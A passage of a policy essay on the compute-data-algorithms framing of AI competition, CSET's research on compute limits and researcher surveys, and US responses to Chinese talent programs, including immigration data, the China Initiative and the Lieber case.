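Here C is the compute used for training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by 5%, if there is enough data. These are small gains for a lot of money, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as diminishing returns. But they were predictable, so a developer could estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and GPT-3 then extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude with little deviation.

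The formula alone doesn't make compute the most important input. Kaplan and colleagues found that developers had to increase model size, data and compute together, and that returns fell if either data or model size stayed fixed. Compute looked most important because they estimated that the need for data grew slowly. With ten times the compute, the best plan was a model about five times larger and not quite twice as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised this with a model called Chinchilla and found that data should grow about as fast as the model, so data was scarcer than it had seemed when Buchanan wrote his essay.

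Buchanan and his colleagues needed an input that was important and that the United States could restrict, but compute didn't have to be the most important input. Matheny asked in the White House whether there were ten more opportunities like chips. Looking back, Buchanan said that the government later did something similar with biology equipment, but that he knew of nothing else on the same scale.

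### Did compute hit a limit?

CSET's own researchers soon doubted that the growth in compute could last. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) projected the cost of continuing the 3.4-month doubling at Google's cloud prices. GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train, and probably closer to $4.6 million. A model on the trend line would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027.

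Chip supply was a similar constraint. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. Lohn and Musser also thought that communication between thousands of chips would cause congestion. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They therefore advised policymakers to concentrate on attracting and training talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute.

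The trend of more than elevenfold growth a year did break. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. But over six years, that still multiplies compute by more than 15,000. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on scale. Their arithmetic was right, but they drew the policy conclusion too quickly. Their point about supply may yet matter, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training compute can't grow faster than that indefinitely.

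### Compute or talent?

In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers, as described in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). It compiled contact details for 27,172 US-affiliated researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and for 3,894 people in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, equivalent to less than 2% of the people on the lists. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

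| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

Researchers also said they had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one because of compute. Most (59%) strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, more than said the same of any other factor, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive progress over the next decade. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms rose from 31% for the previous decade to 53% for the next.

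In its 2023 report on the survey, CSET concluded that compute was not "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress, which is reasonable as a description of the whole field. But the researchers who used the most compute, and who resemble the developers of leading models, worried most about getting enough of it. Musser (2023) objected that policy should fit the AI field as a whole, not "a few important but anomalous language models". Such models have since become the center of the industry, and the chip controls were never meant to slow down typical university projects. Compute now makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

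### Efficient models and other inputs

The more serious challenge since 2025 has come from China. DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The best Chinese models are now so close to the American ones that the difference hardly matters for drafting text or writing routine code. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Buchanan had warned that they could backfire in roughly this way.

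The usual reply is that efficiency also helps whoever has more compute. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given result, a company with five times as many chips can adopt it and still do five times as much. The historical record gives this some support, since developers did not buy fewer chips as algorithms improved. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recognition system, by a factor of 25. Lohn and Musser compare that with the 300,000-fold growth in compute over the same period.

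This reply works better for a race to build the best model than for an attempt to keep a rival below some fixed level of ability, since each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips the rival needs to reach that level. Even in the race, a lead in compute may help less than it seems to. By the 2020 formula, a model trained with five times the compute has a loss only about 8% lower. How much that matters depends on what the better model can do, and CSET's *Scaling AI* points out that small improvements in technical performance may lead to valuable or risky capabilities.

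Other critics think three inputs are too few. In *The Weakest Link* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds energy and talent to compute and data, and argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. American data centers used an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 for Chinese ones, but China consumes about twice as much electricity overall as the United States and can direct more of it to AI. The group also expected China to produce 77,000 PhDs in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, although the United States still led in attracting elite AI researchers as of 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds capital and industrial strength to energy and talent.

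Treating energy separately from compute makes sense for policy, because a government that controls chip exports perfectly can still fail to approve power lines, though energy could count as part of compute since chips are useless without it. Talent fits the triad less well. Buchanan placed it under algorithms, but developers also need skilled engineers to make thousands of chips work together and to clean data. By 2023, CSET was listing talented researchers alongside algorithms, data and hardware.

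The original triad is still used to introduce the subject. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, chose Buchanan's paper as the first episode in its series of audio readings.

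## The research on Chinese talent programs

Buchanan placed talent under algorithms in his triad. At CSET, Hannas and his colleagues read Chinese documents to learn how the Chinese government recruits scientists and acquires technology abroad, while Remco Zwetsloot, a research fellow, and others measured how much the United States depends on foreign-born graduates. The center advised the government both to examine researchers' ties to China more closely and to let more foreign researchers stay in the United States.

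### What a recruit gets and gives

The Chinese Communist Party set up the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 because so many of the country's best scientists had settled abroad. As late as 2013, 84% of Chinese graduates with American doctorates in science or engineering were still in the United States five years after finishing. *America Challenges China's National Talent Programs* (Zweig and Kang, 2020) puts the number of the program's participants at about 7,000.

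Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, became the best-known recruit. According to the Justice Department, Wuhan University of Technology offered him up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. In return he was to publish papers and apply for patents in the university's name, train its young researchers and organize conferences.

Few established scientists wanted to give up a good job abroad, so in 2010 the organizers added a part-time track that let Chinese researchers hold a post in China and keep their foreign one. Zweig and Kang found that 75% of the program's Chinese participants remained abroad under this arrangement.

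The part-time posts worried American officials most. Scientists who move back to China take what they already know, but those who keep an American job still have access to a laboratory, its grants and its unpublished results while owing work to a second employer. Zweig and Kang thought the main abuse was "double dipping", in which researchers secretly drew two full-time salaries or held American and Chinese grants at once. They found minimal theft in such cases. They were also concerned about the program's branch for foreigners, through which senior American researchers could take the results of taxpayer-funded work to China, often without breaking any law. Joining a talent program is not itself a crime, as CSET pointed out, but some participants hid their Chinese posts from their American employers.

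### CSET's studies of technology transfer

CSET started with a broad survey, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), which used Chinese sources to list the ways China obtains foreign research. Some were legal, such as joint laboratories and company purchases, and others were plainly illegal, such as espionage and hacking. Hannas and Chang called the rest, including talent programs, "extralegal", meaning that outsiders don't normally examine the transfers, so their legality is unknown.

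Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI transfers were not illegal, which limits what prosecutors can do about them. In its national AI plan of 2017, China told officials to use Thousand Talents to recruit AI experts. When Hannas and Chang searched for the program's name together with AI terms, they found mostly professors at American universities, some of whom had received money from the US Defense Department. They stopped at 100 examples, so their search doesn't show how many American AI researchers the program reached. They also attributed Chinese technology transfer to "a particular mindset", a weaker claim that is hard to test and invites suspicion of individuals because of where they come from.

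Fedasiuk and Weinstein (2020), in *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China*, ran keyword searches on the "About Us" pages of 208 associations of Chinese professionals abroad. They concluded that 126 (61%) advertised that they transferred technology to China, and that these groups had about 145,000 members. Only 27 mentioned specific talent programs.

The keywords were very broad, however, and included "exchange and cooperation" and even "overseas Chinese", which an ordinary social club might use. Fedasiuk and Weinstein also took most of the associations from networks that exist partly to bring expertise to China, and they warned that their sample might not be representative. Members might not know what their association advertised. Comparing the associations' Chinese and English websites gave better evidence. Of 53 associations with websites in both languages, 20 had left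 important material out of the English version, and 19 of those mentioned technology transfer only in Chinese.

The US government was also worried about Chinese students. *The China Scholarship Council* (Fedasiuk 2020) examined the agency through which the Chinese government pays for study abroad. The agency supported about 65,000 students overseas in 2018, or 7% of all Chinese students abroad. If the same share held in the United States, it was paying for about 26,000 of the 370,000 Chinese students there. Even if every recipient had gone to the United States, the share would have been only 18%.

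The council's main program for doctoral students requires them to work in China for at least two years after they finish. If they don't return, their guarantors must repay the scholarship plus a penalty. Fedasiuk doubted that such rules achieved much, since more than 85% of Chinese doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) intended to stay in the United States. But most Chinese students had no scholarship from the council, so the overall rate would be high even if most recipients went home. The small number of recipients better supports his recommendation of "a measured approach".

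### The tracker

In November 2020, Weinstein released CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, an attempt to cover programs beyond Thousand Talents. She and her colleagues searched the public websites of Chinese ministries, state media and universities. They listed 43 national programs and found more than 200 others at lower levels of government. CSET estimated the total at more than 250.

Where the sources allowed, each entry gives the program's founding year, the body in charge, the intended number of recruits per year, the benefits, and any rules on age or education. Users can filter the list by whether a program is still active, which sector it serves, and whether it recruits Chinese citizens in China, the Chinese diaspora or foreigners. Weinstein explained that Chinese documents often use "overseas" for the diaspora and "foreign" for people without Chinese citizenship, so a careless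 translator can confuse the two groups. The residency filter separates full-time programs from part-time ones such as Spring Light, which lets academics keep their jobs abroad if they supply new information or technology.

A catalogue of this kind shows what the Chinese state wants, but not how many people joined the programs, what they passed on or how many broke a law. The recruitment figures are targets, and the count of "more than 250" programs includes some that recruit only inside China, so it overstates the number aimed at American laboratories. The public record was also shrinking, since Beijing had ordered officials in 2018 to stop mentioning Thousand Talents and then renamed it.

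Even so, CSET made a much stronger claim when it introduced the tracker, writing that the programs persuade people to serve Chinese goals "in ways that promote the theft and exchange of critical information". In an essay on the launch, Weinstein added that Chinese theft of intellectual property cost the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. That range includes counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets, so it is of little use for judging talent programs.

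Zweig and Kang argued in May 2020 that the founders of Thousand Talents wanted to reverse a brain drain, not to steal technology. They thought the evidence of massive theft was weak and that Washington was casting suspicion on hundreds of people of Chinese descent. Their argument about the motive is persuasive, and Weinstein also described the part-time programs as a response to failed attempts to bring scientists home. But a program meant to bring scientists home can still reward people who steal. The Diplomat's *China's Science Talent Recruitment Program Draws Fresh Attention* (2020) described an Australian report that linked overseas recruitment stations to alleged economic espionage in at least two cases.

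Two cases are too few to show how common theft was, and the government didn't know either. Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe (2020), in *Overseas Chinese Students and Scholars in China's Drive for Innovation*, wrote for a congressional commission that "a minority of undetermined size" of Chinese students and scholars took part in technology transfer. They added that export controls and intellectual property law did not cover most of the knowledge Beijing wanted. Hannas and Chang had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, and it fits the evidence better than the tracker's reference to theft.

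### The case for easier immigration

CSET's other line of research measured what the United States gained from foreign graduates. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) used an annual government survey of everyone who completes a doctorate at an American university. The survey asks graduates where they intend to live in the following year, and more than 90% answer. About 60% of the new PhDs in computer science and engineering came from abroad. The table gives the share of STEM graduates who planned to stay in the United States.

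| Graduates from | 2000–2005 | 2006–2011 | 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| India | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| South Korea | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| European Union | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Canada | 72% | 72% | 76% |

Zwetsloot and colleagues found little sign that the United States was becoming less attractive. The share of Chinese graduates planning to stay had fallen since the early 2000s, but most of the decline came before 2010, and in computer science nearly 95% still planned to stay in 2016 and 2017. These figures cover plans for only one year, and doctoral graduates are unusually likely to stay. In 2022, CSET found that about 77% of international STEM PhDs had stayed. O'Brien, of the Economic Innovation Group, later estimated that half of master's graduates and under a fifth of bachelor's graduates stay long term.

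The chip industry relies on the same supply of people. Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020), in *The Chipmakers*, estimated that about 40% of the industry's highly skilled workers in the United States were born abroad, most often in India and then China. The number of Americans in relevant graduate programs had stayed at around 90,000 since 1990, while the number of international students had grown from 50,000 to 140,000. Intel hired about 1,500 international graduates a year through Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work after finishing their degrees. Hunt and Zwetsloot wanted Congress to protect that program by law and to remove the per-country limits on green cards that leave Indian and Chinese applicants waiting many years.

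They also recommended visa screening and licenses for access to sensitive technology, if the government used them "judiciously". CSET's experts on technology transfer likewise called for researchers to disclose their funding and for limits on access to sensitive work. Such measures are compatible with easier immigration if they apply to what people do rather than where they were born. A disclosure rule can expose a secret second job without keeping anyone out of the country, and a scientist with a green card has less reason to accept a Chinese offer. Hunt and Zwetsloot thought that screening foreign investments and improving cybersecurity would protect chip technology better than restricting people, and would do less harm to American companies. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) still recommends much the same combination.

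High stay rates don't eliminate the risk. Much chipmaking knowledge comes from experience on the job, so people take it with them when they move. Hunt and Zwetsloot pointed out that a small number of returnees from the United States had helped found Taiwan's chip industry. A government could therefore keep nine out of ten graduates and still lose the few who matter most, but sending more graduates home would make that problem worse.

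The Trump administration took a blunter approach in May 2020, when it barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. In *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, Burke (2021) reported that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas by that fall. He objected that students who had done nothing wrong could lose their visas because of a university's links, and that nearly all major Chinese universities had such links. In CSET's *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, published a month before the ban, Zwetsloot had warned that unilateral restrictions on Chinese talent would generally fail.

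### The China Initiative and the Lieber case

The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to China. Weinstein cited its charges as evidence of how many talent programs were operating. The charges were a poor measure, because a number of the cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT.

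The FBI arrested Lieber in January 2020, and a jury convicted him in December 2021 on six counts that, according to Fox News, related to lying about his Wuhan contract. He served two days in prison and six months under house arrest. Prosecutors never charged him with stealing technology, so his conviction supports the complaint about secrecy and double dipping more than the one about theft.

Times Higher Education's *US academic convicted over China ties joins Tsinghua University* reported that he then took up a chair at Tsinghua. By May 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026), he was running a state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen that develops electronics for the human brain. The prosecution enforced the disclosure rules, but he now works full-time in China.

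Unlike Lieber, many of the other defendants were of Chinese descent. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who reviewed it, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but he concluded that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a harmful perception that they did.

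### New rules on disclosure

By then the government was moving from prosecutions to conditions on research money. On January 14, 2021, six days before leaving office, President Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to set common rules on what researchers must disclose and requiring universities with large federal grants to run research security programs. The White House science office that Matheny joined in March had to carry it out. CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021) lists him as a speaker on China at a meeting about research security that same week. The office published guidance for the agencies in January 2022.

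Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which requires agencies to deny research grants to anyone in a "malign" foreign talent program. Such a program must have a sponsor that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or appears on certain government lists. It must also reward researchers for acts such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement. Conference talks and joint papers generally don't count. The law is much closer to CSET's advice than the 2020 visa ban was, because it specifies the conduct the government objects to. But Congress left out the immigration half of that advice, dropping a House-passed provision that would have exempted foreign STEM PhDs from the limits on green cards.

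### Where Chinese AI researchers work now

Most of the researchers CSET hoped to keep have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

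Fewer newcomers seem to be replacing them. Researchers with first degrees from China made up 29% of the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019. *China is winning the AI talent race* repeated the analysis with 600 papers from 2025 and found that their share had risen to 51%, while the American share had fallen from about 20% to 12%. More of the Chinese graduates now stay in China. American institutions nevertheless depend more on Chinese graduates than they did, with about 35% of their authors holding Chinese first degrees in 2025, up from 27% in 2019. Chinese institutions have also grown stronger. At another AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for over half of the papers and the United States for about 32%, according to The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026).

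American visa policy has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but by August President Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 of them. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The government later said the fee did not apply to people already in the country who changed from a student visa, so it mainly deters companies from hiring people who live abroad.

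China, by contrast, introduced the K visa on October 1, 2025, for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer. Researchers in the 2025 NeurIPS sample submitted their papers before either the American fee or the K visa existed, so only later data will show how those changes affect where researchers go.
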